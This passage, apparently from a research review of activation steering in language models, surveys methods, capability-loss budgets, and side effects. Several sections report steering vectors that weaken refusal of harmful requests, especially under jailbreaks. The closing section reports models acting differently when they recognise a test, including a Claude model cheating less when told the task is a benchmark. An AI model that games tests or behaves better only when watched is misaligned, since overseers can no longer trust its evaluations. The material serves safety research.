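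Dynamic scaling instead steers strongly only when a detector finds the unwanted behaviour. Its success depends on the detector, since a missed case gets little or no steering. In AxBench, linear probes detected concepts well but steered poorly, so a probe could serve as the detector while a different vector does the steering.

Other methods make the decision token by token. They measure how far an activation h extends along the steering vector and leave it alone if it exceeds a threshold c. One version moves the remaining activations exactly to the threshold. For a vector v of length 1, the rule is

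h → h + (c − h · v) v, if h · v is below c

An activation just below the threshold gets a small push, and one far below gets a large push.

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) kept the strength fixed and allowed every method to steer the same share of tokens, so differences in the results come from which tokens each method selects. Their simpler method steers the tokens least aligned with the target. It evaluates each token separately, so it can't distinguish a brief dip in alignment from a lasting drift away from the target.

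Their more elaborate method remembers recent tokens. Let e be how far the current token falls short of the target alignment, in standard deviations, and let ē be a running average of recent shortfalls. The method steers the token with probability

p = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē

limited to values between 0 and 1. Suppose p₀ = 0.2, κ₁ = 0.1 and κ₂ = 0.3, and each new token contributes a fifth of the running average. If the text has been on target and one token falls short by one standard deviation, p is 0.36. If ten tokens in a row fall short by the same amount, p rises to 0.57.

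A method that reacts to its own effects could overcorrect and swing back and forth. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that a certain range of κ₁ and κ₂ prevents this if steering shifts alignment linearly. However, the running average gives old errors less and less weight, so the method reduces a persistent shortfall but doesn't eliminate it.

In experiments on two models and three targets, the two methods changed behaviour more and preserved fluency better than other ways of selecting the same share of tokens. Their lead was largest when that share was small. When the target was lower toxicity, they were the only selective methods that both judges preferred to the unsteered model for following instructions at every share tested.

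Choosing carefully which tokens to steer reduces unnecessary pushes, but it can't correct a poor vector. On an anti-steerable question, the push still goes the wrong way.

### Rotation and curved paths

Adding a vector at right angles to an activation both turns the activation and lengthens it. Normalisation removes the extra length from the next step's input, but the activation itself stays longer, so everything that later layers add has a smaller relative effect. Rotation avoids this by turning the activation without changing its length.

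Vu and Nguyen's angular steering rotates activations within a fixed plane that contains the direction of the behaviour. It turns the part of the activation inside the plane to a chosen angle and leaves the rest unchanged. This can move the activation by at most twice the length of the part inside the plane, so if that part has length 10, the limit is 20. Steering by adding a vector has no such limit, because the coefficient that scales the vector can be arbitrarily large. Dang and Ngo's selective steering rotates activations only in layers where those of the two groups of prompts separate clearly.

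A simpler way to keep the length fixed is to add the vector and then rescale the sum to the original length. Eshraghi and colleagues include this step. Unlike plain addition, it can shrink what the activation held before steering. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, the sum at η = 1 is 1.41 times as long as the original, so rescaling shrinks the original content to 71% of its size. At η = 3, it shrinks to 32%. What the later layers add then keeps its usual weight, but the information already in the activation counts for less beside it.

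If a concept's intensity is the length of its vector, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, then keeping the activation's total length fixed means that strengthening one concept weakens the others, which can also harm the output. Letting the length grow up to a set maximum might avoid the worst effects of both fixed length and unlimited growth.

Straight pushes and simple rotations can both miss the regions where natural activations lie. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight push from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of that circle. Halfway along, the activation is only 22% as far from the centre as a real day is, and the later layers rarely received such activations in training. A path that follows the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

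Methods that follow such curves are often called manifold steering. A commenter on the Gemma post suggested that larger models may arrange concepts in more complicated shapes, so that a straight push leaves the natural region sooner. If so, the range shrinks because the added vector is straight, and a better path might restore it. But finding the curve takes examples at many points along it. Days of the week provide these points, whereas it is much less clear what examples would mark the degrees of honesty between a lie and a frank answer.

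### GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model

In November 2026, a form of steering reduced repetition in a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5 0.8B. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's mathematics by editing its weights without training. The model often repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens, and 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, reached the 32,768-token limit. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, which reduced the share of answers reaching the limit to 33.1% and raised the score from 7.9% to 48.1%.

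Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how the edit works. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each consisting of some productive reasoning and a version that went round in circles. From these it computed a difference of means for looping, u, scaled to length 1. Astra then edited the output vectors of neurons in layers 15 and 19. For a neuron with output vector w, the product u · w measures how strongly the neuron pushes towards looping when it is active. The edit is

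w → w − α (u · w) u

At α = 1, the neuron no longer pushes along u at all. At α = 6, a neuron that used to push by 1 towards looping pushes by 5 away from it. Astra tried several versions on fresh batches of training problems:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| Every neuron in both layers, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every neuron in both layers, α = 2 | 43% |
| Every neuron in both layers, α = 3 | 48% |
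| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The random direction barely helped, so the direction of u mattered. For the final version, Astra picked the 64 neurons in each layer that contributed most to looping. This version applied the strongest push to the fewest neurons, but small differences in accuracy are hard to interpret because the batches differed.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, argue that the edit is another form of activation steering. The edited neurons add a multiple of u to the residual stream, as a steering vector would, but the multiple depends on how active those neurons are and is zero when they are inactive. They improved the result further by training a second vector that sets how strongly to push along u.

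Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for neurons and strengths with a calculation that takes minutes. The aim is a push that is strong on looping tokens and close to zero on productive ones, while changing as few weights as possible. With only 8 neurons per layer, this version scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. A direction computed from the small model's own answers, instead of Astra's eight short texts, scored 47.8%. Wang and colleagues also found that the short texts worked substantially better.

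The edit stopped the model from looping but did not teach it any mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% at the same token limit with its long reasoning mode off, the default setting. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The edit to Qwen also helped on other tasks where looping had hurt performance, raising its IFEval score from 21% to 62%.

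Looping was a good target for steering because it is a single, easily recognised fault, and four pairs of texts were enough to capture it. Even so, a user who only wanted better answers to maths problems could have got about the same score by leaving the reasoning mode off.

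## How much steering seven behaviours allow before capability is lost

Text collapse comes too late to serve as a safety limit, so Raj looked for a tighter one, the strongest steering that lowers a model's accuracy on standard tests by no more than a fixed amount. Raj applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to steer the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had steered in Llama 2. The changes in behaviour mostly held up on new questions, but the limits on lost accuracy did so less often, and they didn't protect abilities that the tests left out.

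### The search for a coefficient

Raj split the questions for each behaviour into one set for making the vector, one for the search and one for the final test. Sycophancy had 900, 300 and 300 questions, while corrigibility, the smallest dataset, had 204, 68 and 68. The behaviour score is the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, counting only the two answer options. A gain of 0.10 means this probability moved ten percentage points in the intended direction.

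Raj chose the layer first, based only on how much steering changed behaviour. For each candidate layer, Raj added the largest increase in the behaviour at any positive coefficient to the largest decrease at any negative one, and kept the layer with the highest total. Another layer might have damaged capability less with a slightly smaller effect on behaviour, so the results may understate what CAA can achieve within a given limit on capability loss.

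Next came the coefficient. At the chosen layer, Raj tried nine values from −2 to 2 and measured accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the plausible continuation of an event). For each test, Raj calculated the change in accuracy and its 95% confidence interval. A coefficient was acceptable if

lower end of the interval ≥ −budget, on all three tests

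with a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Suppose HellaSwag accuracy falls by 1 point, with an interval from −2.2 to 0.2. That coefficient fails the 1% budget but meets the 3% budget. Among the acceptable coefficients, Raj took the one with the largest gain in behaviour. An unsteered model loses nothing, so the search could also end at α = 0.

Raj then froze the layer and coefficient and tested them on questions not used in the search. To pass, a setting had to produce a behavioural gain whose interval lay above zero and stay within the same budget on all three accuracy tests. Raj did not adjust the settings that failed.

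### Results on new questions

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering give 56 combinations for each budget:

| Budget | No steering chosen | Steering chosen | Passed both final tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioural effects were very stable between the search and new questions. The same coefficient was often best under more than one budget, so the search produced only 109 distinct settings with some steering. Their average gain was 0.125 during the search and 0.124 on new questions, and the rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. An operator can therefore estimate a vector's average effect fairly well from a few hundred questions of the same kind. Because these are averages, the effect could still reverse on individual questions, as Tan and colleagues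 found.

Lost accuracy caused most of the failures. At the 1% budget, 23 of the 24 steered settings kept their behavioural gain, but only 9 stayed within the budget. At 3%, 48 of 55 kept their gain and 44 stayed within the budget. Raising the budget from 3% to 5% helped little.

No model was safest at every budget. At the 1% budget, Mistral passed with 4 of its 5 steered settings and Llama 2 with none of its 3. At 3%, Mistral had the lowest pass rate, 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 the highest, 12 of 14. The test that set the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag for the other three models, so checking MMLU alone would have missed some of the damage.

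### Why a 1% budget is hard to confirm

Raj cautions that the low pass rate at 1% may partly reflect strict confidence bounds instead of real damage. A formula for comparing two models on the same questions, given by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, shows how large this effect could be. For N questions, the 95% interval is approximately

average change ± 1.96 × √(variance of the changes / N)

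Each question scores +1 if steering corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a correct answer wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose steering corrects 1% of the answers and spoils another 1%, so the true loss is zero. The variance of the scores is then 0.02, and on the 1,500 MMLU questions in the final test, the interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the measured change. If the test measured a loss of 0.3 points by chance, the interval would extend past the 1% budget.

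With the numbers of questions in Raj's final test, this harmless setting would meet the 1% budget on all three tests only about four times in ten, if chance errors on the tests are independent. It would meet the 3% budget almost every time. The 2% is an assumption, but the example shows that a pass rate of 37.5% could occur without any real loss of ability. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the 11 settings that exceeded the 3% budget.

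### Comparison with control vectors

The study's strongest evidence that the learned direction matters comes from its control vectors. For each of the 109 settings, Raj compared the real vector with up to 20 random vectors of the same length, 20 vectors made with swapped labels, and up to 20 random vectors scaled to change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about as much as the real vector did.

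| Vector | Average gain | Settings where CAA beat nearly all the controls |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 0.124 | |
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Swapped labels | 0.001 | 72.5% |
| Random, same disturbance | 0.003 | 84% |

"Nearly all" means CAA's gain was above the 97.5th percentile of the controls. That percentile is a rough estimate because there were so few vectors per setting.

The near-zero average for swapped labels can hide strong effects that cancel each other. In the invented cheerfulness example, the two differences were (2, −1) and (2, 3). Swapping labels at random gives (2, 1), (−2, −1), (0, 2) or (0, −2) with equal probability. The first is the steering vector itself and the second is its exact opposite, so their effects cancel in the average. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) reports the same problem with 128 real examples in Qwen3 14B. A quarter of the swapped-label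 vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the real one, and adding more examples doesn't necessarily fix this.

The share of settings where CAA won is therefore more informative than the average. For Llama 3.1, CAA beat nearly all the swapped-label vectors in only 53% of settings. The comparison with the two kinds of random vector is clearer, because they seldom point along the steering vector. Random vectors that are equally long or equally disruptive usually change the behaviour less than CAA does.

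### What the budgets did not protect

After fixing the settings for the 3% budget, Raj measured two abilities that the search had not used. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, rose by 6.63%. Perplexity tended to rise more at higher relative strength (η), with a rank correlation of 0.82 between η and the increase in cross-entropy. This agrees with Taimeskhanov and colleagues' prediction that stronger steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

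The GSM8K result is less certain, because Raj used only 64 questions. The average loss is six or seven questions, and only 14 of the 56 conditions had an interval that excluded zero. If steering changed a fifth of the answers, an interval on 64 questions would extend about 11 points either side, and a true 10-point loss would go undetected about half the time, so the other 42 conditions are weak evidence that steering did no harm. But Bowyer and colleagues found that common intervals, including the resampling kind that Raj used, are often too narrow on small tests, so some of the 14 losses may be due to chance. All 56 conditions also used the same 64 questions, and if those questions were unusually sensitive to steering, every loss would be exaggerated.

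A loss on mathematics is still plausible. The three protected tests only compare given answers, whereas GSM8K requires the model to write several steps while being steered, and one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) reports a similar weakness with a different method, which uses one model's activations to steer another. Across 20 pairs of models, weak steering could correct answers on GSM8K, but stronger steering destroyed the output. Models could be steered more strongly on short factual questions before this happened.

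### Effects among the seven behaviours

Raj also tested whether steering one behaviour changes the other six, applying every vector at the same relative strength, η = 0.20, at seven depths in each model. This gave 1,176 measurements. When two behaviours' vectors pointed in similar directions, steering one tended to move the other the same way, but the rank correlation was only 0.29. The size of the cosine similarity was almost unrelated to the size of the effect, with a correlation of 0.04. An operator can therefore get some indication of a side effect's direction by comparing vectors, but has to steer the model to find out how large the effect is.

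These effects were small on average, peaking at 0.036 about 42% of the way through the model and staying between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. In the three models with 32 layers, 42% corresponds to layer 13, which Raj's search selected in 15 of 21 cases. Choosing a layer for its effect on the target behaviour may therefore also favour layers with larger effects on other behaviours.

### From multiple choice to free text

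The vectors worked fairly well on new subjects as long as the format stayed the same. Raj made sycophancy vectors from questions about language technology and applied them to political questions, and vice versa. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 conditions, and in 9 of them the interval excluded zero. Where a vector clearly worked on its original subject, it typically kept a little under half its effect on the other. Hallucination vectors also shifted answers in the intended direction in 7 of 8 conditions on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

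Steering free text was harder, as earlier work had suggested. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model agreed when the question listed "yes" and "no" as options, but without them it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

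Raj generated answers to 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, using the settings from the 3% budget. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated each answer from 0 to 4 for the behaviour without knowing how Raj had steered it:

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

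Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it did not increase them. Hallucination rose whether Raj added or subtracted the hallucination vector. This suggests that disturbing the activations made the models less accurate, and that this outweighed any effect of the vector's direction.

The averages also leave out some of the worst answers. In Llama 3.1, 7 of 24 answers steered away from refusal and 5 of 24 steered towards hallucination had not ended by 4,096 tokens. Raj dropped the prompts for these answers from the comparison, along with the matching unsteered and oppositely steered answers. Both coefficients had met the 3% budget in the search because its test only compares given options, so it can't detect an answer that never ends.

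Raj did not check the judge against human ratings. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) did check theirs in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, which tested the original CAA vectors in two Llama 2 models. Their three language-model judges agreed closely with people on 180 answers. Adding the sycophancy vector raised sycophancy in free text but slightly lowered the multiple-choice score. The refusal vector produced a large gain on multiple choice and none in free text. Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss an effect that appears in free text, or show one that does not. Unlike Raj, they found a clear rise in hallucination when they added the hallucination vector, but they set no limit on the loss of accuracy.

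### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap may come from letter biases like those that Tan and colleagues found. Gao and colleagues made vectors from questions on whether an action is taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given setting, then reassigned the letters without changing the vector. Under all five new assignments, the vector moved the scores more towards the original letter than towards the original meaning. One component, with 15.4% of the vector's squared length, accounted for 96.3% of this effect. In a different dataset of moral judgements, the vectors mostly moved the scores towards the original meaning. The CAA datasets balance A and B, which should remove much of this component but not every letter bias.

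Vectors made from full answers can steer free text much better. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had three models write answers under system prompts that encouraged or discouraged a behaviour, then averaged the activations over each whole answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting vectors raised hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B from 0.26 to 0.98 and corrigibility in Qwen3.5 9B from 0.38 to 0.99. Survival instinct in the Qwen model barely changed. The way the vector is made therefore explains at least part of the gap. But the researchers only tried to increase the behaviours and did not limit the loss of accuracy, so these vectors might have smaller effects within one of Raj's budgets.

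Hundia and colleagues also noticed that a judge can mistake nonsense for hallucination. They excluded any setting at which more than a few of the 32 answers were not fluent. The same mistake could have contributed to the rise in hallucination under both positive and negative steering in Raj's study.

Their study also offers a way to choose a layer with fewer test runs. They ranked layers by Braun's discriminability index d′, which measures how well the positive and negative examples separate. For the vectors averaged over whole answers, trying only the three best-ranked layers typically gave the same improvement as trying all 22, with 15 test runs instead of 110. They also tried to judge whether steering had succeeded from an answer's position along the steering direction. This worked for three of the five behaviours on multiple choice but was unreliable in free text, so someone still has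 to read the answers.

### Reporting a safe coefficient

Raj's results show that the limit depends on the model, the behaviour, the direction of steering and the layer, so a report should give all of these along with the relative strength η. A statement such as "α = 1 is safe" leaves out most of what an operator needs. The report should also name the tests used to set the limit, the loss allowed and the answer format. A coefficient that stays within a 3% loss limit on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag may still lower arithmetic scores by ten points.

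The report should also give the number of test questions. If steering changes a fifth of the answers on a test, measuring a loss to within 3 points takes about 850 questions, far more than the 64 in Raj's GSM8K test. The operator should set aside these questions before the search, because a coefficient that just meets the budget on the search data may have done so by luck.

Larger models may allow more steering. Braun and colleagues found in their summarisation study that larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the article at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. The steering method also matters in large models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method kept Llama 3.3 70B within about 3 points of its unsteered MMLU score at every coefficient tested, while another lowered the model's scores on a conversation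 test when used to increase honesty.

A steering budget also compares steering only with leaving the model unsteered. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, combining eleven measures of side effects, including mathematics, safety and social bias. Methods with stronger effects on the target behaviour generally had more side effects, and no activation steering method had a stronger effect than a written prompt without also doing more damage overall. A company that wants less flattery should therefore run the same tests on a prompt before choosing a steering coefficient.

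## Effects on behaviour that was not the target

A vector can stay within every accuracy budget and still change how a model treats dangerous requests, because tests such as MMLU don't measure that. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the word specificity for whether steering changes only its target, and they test it in three parts:

- General ability: the model still writes fluently and does unrelated tasks as well as before.
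- Related behaviour: the behaviours closest to the target stay as they were.
- Robustness: those related behaviours also hold when the inputs change, for example when a user tries to trick the model.

Their test case was overrefusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to reject harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The vector should make the model answer these requests while preserving a related behaviour, the refusal of harmful ones. To test robustness, the researchers combined harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

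### Robustness failed

Goyal and Daumé III compared five steering methods on four models with two to eight billion parameters. For each method, they picked the coefficient that best raised compliance with the lookalikes while keeping compliance with harmful requests low. They also designed every method to preserve refusal of harmful requests, in most cases by adding examples of such refusals to the training data. The table gives the results for difference of means, before and after steering. Safety is 1 minus the answers' harm score from Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for detecting harmful content.

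| Model | Lookalikes answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Steering had little effect on general ability in most cases. The main exception was a vector trained to make compliant answers more likely, which lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points. Safety on plain harmful requests fell by at most 0.10. With a jailbreak added, safety fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all 20 combinations of method and model. Results were similar without the measures to preserve refusal.

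In Qwen, harmful requests with a jailbreak had activations close to those of harmless requests. The researchers suggest that a vector that pushes harmless-looking inputs towards compliance therefore does the same to jailbroken requests. The search for a coefficient probably contributed, because it penalised compliance with plain harmful requests but included no jailbreaks. An operator could add jailbreaks to the search, though Goyal and Daumé III warn that the result may not generalise to new attacks.

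### Harmless traits can weaken refusal

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA vectors for traits that, unlike overrefusal, have no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness, self-awareness and coordinating with other AIs. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and gave each model 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreaks. GPT-4o mini judged how often the models gave unsafe answers.

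Steering typically changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points without a jailbreak. But in Qwen 14B, steering towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a jailbreak raised it to 80%. Across all models and conditions, the largest increase from steering was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50 points.

A trait's name was a poor guide to how its vector affected safety. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made unsafe answers more common, which makes some sense because both traits suggest going along with the user. The vector for coordinating with other AIs made unsafe answers less common, and so did one for opposing LGBTQ rights. Along with this apparent safety benefit, the latter made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

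Li and colleagues trace these effects to overlap with a refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding a vector that points partly along this direction should strengthen refusal, and adding one that points partly against it should weaken it. They compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on unsafe answers under one of the jailbreaks. The similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in this effect across vectors in five of the six models, but 2% in Qwen 3B, the smallest model.

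The relationship was steeper in larger models. In Qwen 32B, lowering the similarity by 0.1 was associated with about 19 more percentage points of unsafe answers per unit of α, compared with fewer than 4 in Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. However, the same α can correspond to a different relative steering strength in each model, so stronger steering may explain some of the difference.

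To test whether the overlap causes the effect, they removed it from each vector before steering:

v → v − (v · r) r

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. If r were (0, 1), for example, the invented cheerfulness vector (2, 1) would become (2, 0). Removing the overlap reduced the average change in unsafe answers by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models, and by 11% in Qwen 3B.

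This is surprisingly little, given how well similarity to r predicted the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, of which r is only one, or that later layers may recreate the removed part. If the first explanation is right, an operator could use similarity to r to spot risky vectors but not to repair them, because vectors that overlap with r also tend to overlap with the other directions.

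### Reducing the safety cost

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, August 2026) reported a more effective repair. Li and Kasneci trained a new direction for each steering vector, removed that direction instead of a known refusal direction, and restored the vector to its original length. In training, they sought the direction whose removal best preserved refusal of harmful requests, subject to two constraints. On prompts about the target behaviour, the steered model's output had to stay close to its output with the original vector, and the model could not refuse more harmless requests than it did without steering.

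They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness at α = 1. The table shows the average rate of unsafe answers over the three behaviours and seven conditions, one with plain harmful requests and six with jailbreaks:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
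| Trained direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The improvement extended to three kinds of jailbreak that the researchers had not used in training. In Llama's worst condition, the rate fell from 51.2% with the original vector to 8.3% with the repaired one, still above the unsteered model's worst rate of 4.7%.

The repaired vectors kept most or all of the intended change in behaviour, averaging 105% of the original change in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it lowered the Qwen 14B figure to about 75%. Refusals of borderline harmless requests rose to at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's rate.

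Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. Their results support this for three behaviours, which they selected for being easy to steer. The separation also depends on their two constraints. When they dropped both for the corrigibility vector in Llama, unsafe answers fell slightly further, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the model became less corrigible than without steering.

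The repair makes steering less convenient. For the two smaller models, training took about 90 minutes per vector on a data-centre graphics processor. It used 1,844 harmful requests, along with examples of harmless requests and of the target behaviour. The trained directions for different behaviours overlapped but weren't interchangeable, so each new vector needs its own training run.

### A two-sided test for sycophancy

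A vector can also fail on behaviour so close to the target that an ordinary test counts the failure as success. Suppose a company subtracts a sycophancy vector and its assistant agrees less often with users' mistaken opinions. The assistant may have become less deferential, or it may just say "no" more often. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, separates the two by testing both sides of every topic:

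1. Write two opposing statements for each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". Include matters of taste as well as settled facts.
2. In separate conversations with identical wording, present each statement as the user's opinion and ask whether the model agrees, yes or no. Repeat this (Buchan used 20 trials) and record how often it agrees with each side.
3. Sort the topics by the unsteered answers. Agreement above 60% with both sides counts as sycophantic. A gap of more than 40 points between the sides indicates that the model has a view of its own.
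4. Repeat the questions with steering. Agreement should fall on the sycophantic topics but not on correct statements. If both fall by the same proportion, the vector just produces disagreement.

Buchan applied the test to Llama 3 8B with 25 topics. The vector was the average activation before disagreeing answers minus the average before agreeing ones. At α = 2, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. Agreement fell by 14% on correct statements with a similar starting rate, and by 20% over all the settled facts. The model became less likely to affirm that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism.

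A one-sided test that used only false statements would have missed this. The unsteered model agreed with statements such as "the Earth is flat" less than 6% of the time, so steering had almost no room to change those answers. A one-sided test can also make a preference look like sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it mostly disagreed when the claim was reversed.

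The vector still affected sycophantic agreement far more than correct agreement. In a smaller test, it reduced sycophantic agreement by 75 points more than correct agreement. With a random direction, the two reductions differed by only 7 points, so general disturbance to the model doesn't explain the pattern. But the large drop in sycophancy is hard to interpret, because a steered model that rejects both "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats" may be treating the two as equal, or may have switched from agreeing with users to contradicting them.

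The wording of the prompt mattered even more. The original prompt asked the model to talk like a friend having a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, the unsteered model agreed on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time, so there was little sycophancy to remove. Steering at α = 1 still reduced agreement with correct statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the casual prompt. Leaving such a vector on all the time could therefore do the most harm in conversations where the model is already least sycophantic.

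These results come from one model. Buchan also tried Mistral 7B, but steering reduced its sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little to test specificity. The two-sided test works for any behaviour with a counterpart that should stay unchanged. A vector against hallucination, for instance, should reduce unsupported claims but not supported ones.

### Which side effects recur

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects more broadly with a benchmark that first appeared in 2025 as SteeringControl. They used five methods to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then measured changes on 18 datasets. Their summary measure, which they call entanglement, covers all the datasets outside the target area:

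entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out and gives large changes more weight. Improvements also count as side effects, which suits an operator who wants a vector to change only the target behaviour.

Social behaviours, including sycophancy and encouraging users to prolong a conversation, worsened most, by up to 76%. Moral judgement and political views also changed considerably, and the changes were hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers up to 28% to the left and another's up to 25% to the right. Reducing one form of bias sometimes increased another.

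Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2%. But steering may harm reasoning more than this figure suggests, because the main reasoning tests were multiple-choice, and Raj found losses on GSM8K when models had to write out their working.

Siu and colleagues also tested conditional steering, which applies the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of a chosen kind of prompt. It usually reduced side effects without weakening the intended effect, but it didn't eliminate them. When they steered Llama against contradicting the supplied text, even conditional steering made the model more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests. Conditional steering worked poorly when bias was the target, because the bias questions resembled ordinary prompts and the steering switched on too often.

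In the October 2026 evaluation by Yang and colleagues, none of the 19 activation steering methods beat a written prompt overall, though some did better than the prompt on particular side effects. The overall comparison weights its eleven measures equally, so an operator who cares mainly about one of them might reach a different conclusion. Methods that train the steering vector usually balanced the intended effect against side effects better than methods that compute it directly, such as difference of means.

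Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target behaviour. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains, which suggests that the vector's direction caused them, not just the small disturbance to the activations.

Yang and colleagues also tested vectors made from English examples on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference-of-means vectors added almost as much of the target concept as in English (0.309 points compared with 0.314, on a scale from 0 to 2). But relevance to the user's instruction fell by 0.61, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency fell by 0.58, compared with 0.26. Checking only for the target concept would have missed these larger losses.

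## Steering away a model's awareness of being tested

AI companies also use steering to find out how a model might behave outside a test. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so auditors steer against that recognition and check whether its behaviour gets worse. Side effects of steering are a particular problem here, because an auditor can mistake them for a tendency the model had been hiding.

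### Why auditors steer

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether it states this or only represents it internally. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows that this awareness can change behaviour substantially. The task tempted Anthropic's Claude models to take a dishonest shortcut. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a single task, and peralice calls the work tentative.

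Steering acts on the activations, so in principle it can reduce a model's awareness of being tested whether or not the model mentions the test. An auditor who only set aside transcripts that mention a test would miss the cases where the model is aware of it but doesn't say so.

However, removing awareness doesn't always make behaviour worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering towards test awareness made models carry out harmful hypothetical tasks more often, perhaps because they treated the situation as unreal and compliance as harmless. On tasks with real data, the effect differed between models. Steering Qwen3 towards unawareness doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks.

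### A model with a known answer

Auditors don't know how a commercial model really behaves in deployment, so they can't check whether steering makes the model behave that way. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by training a model to change one harmless behaviour in tests, its use of type hints. These are notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds.

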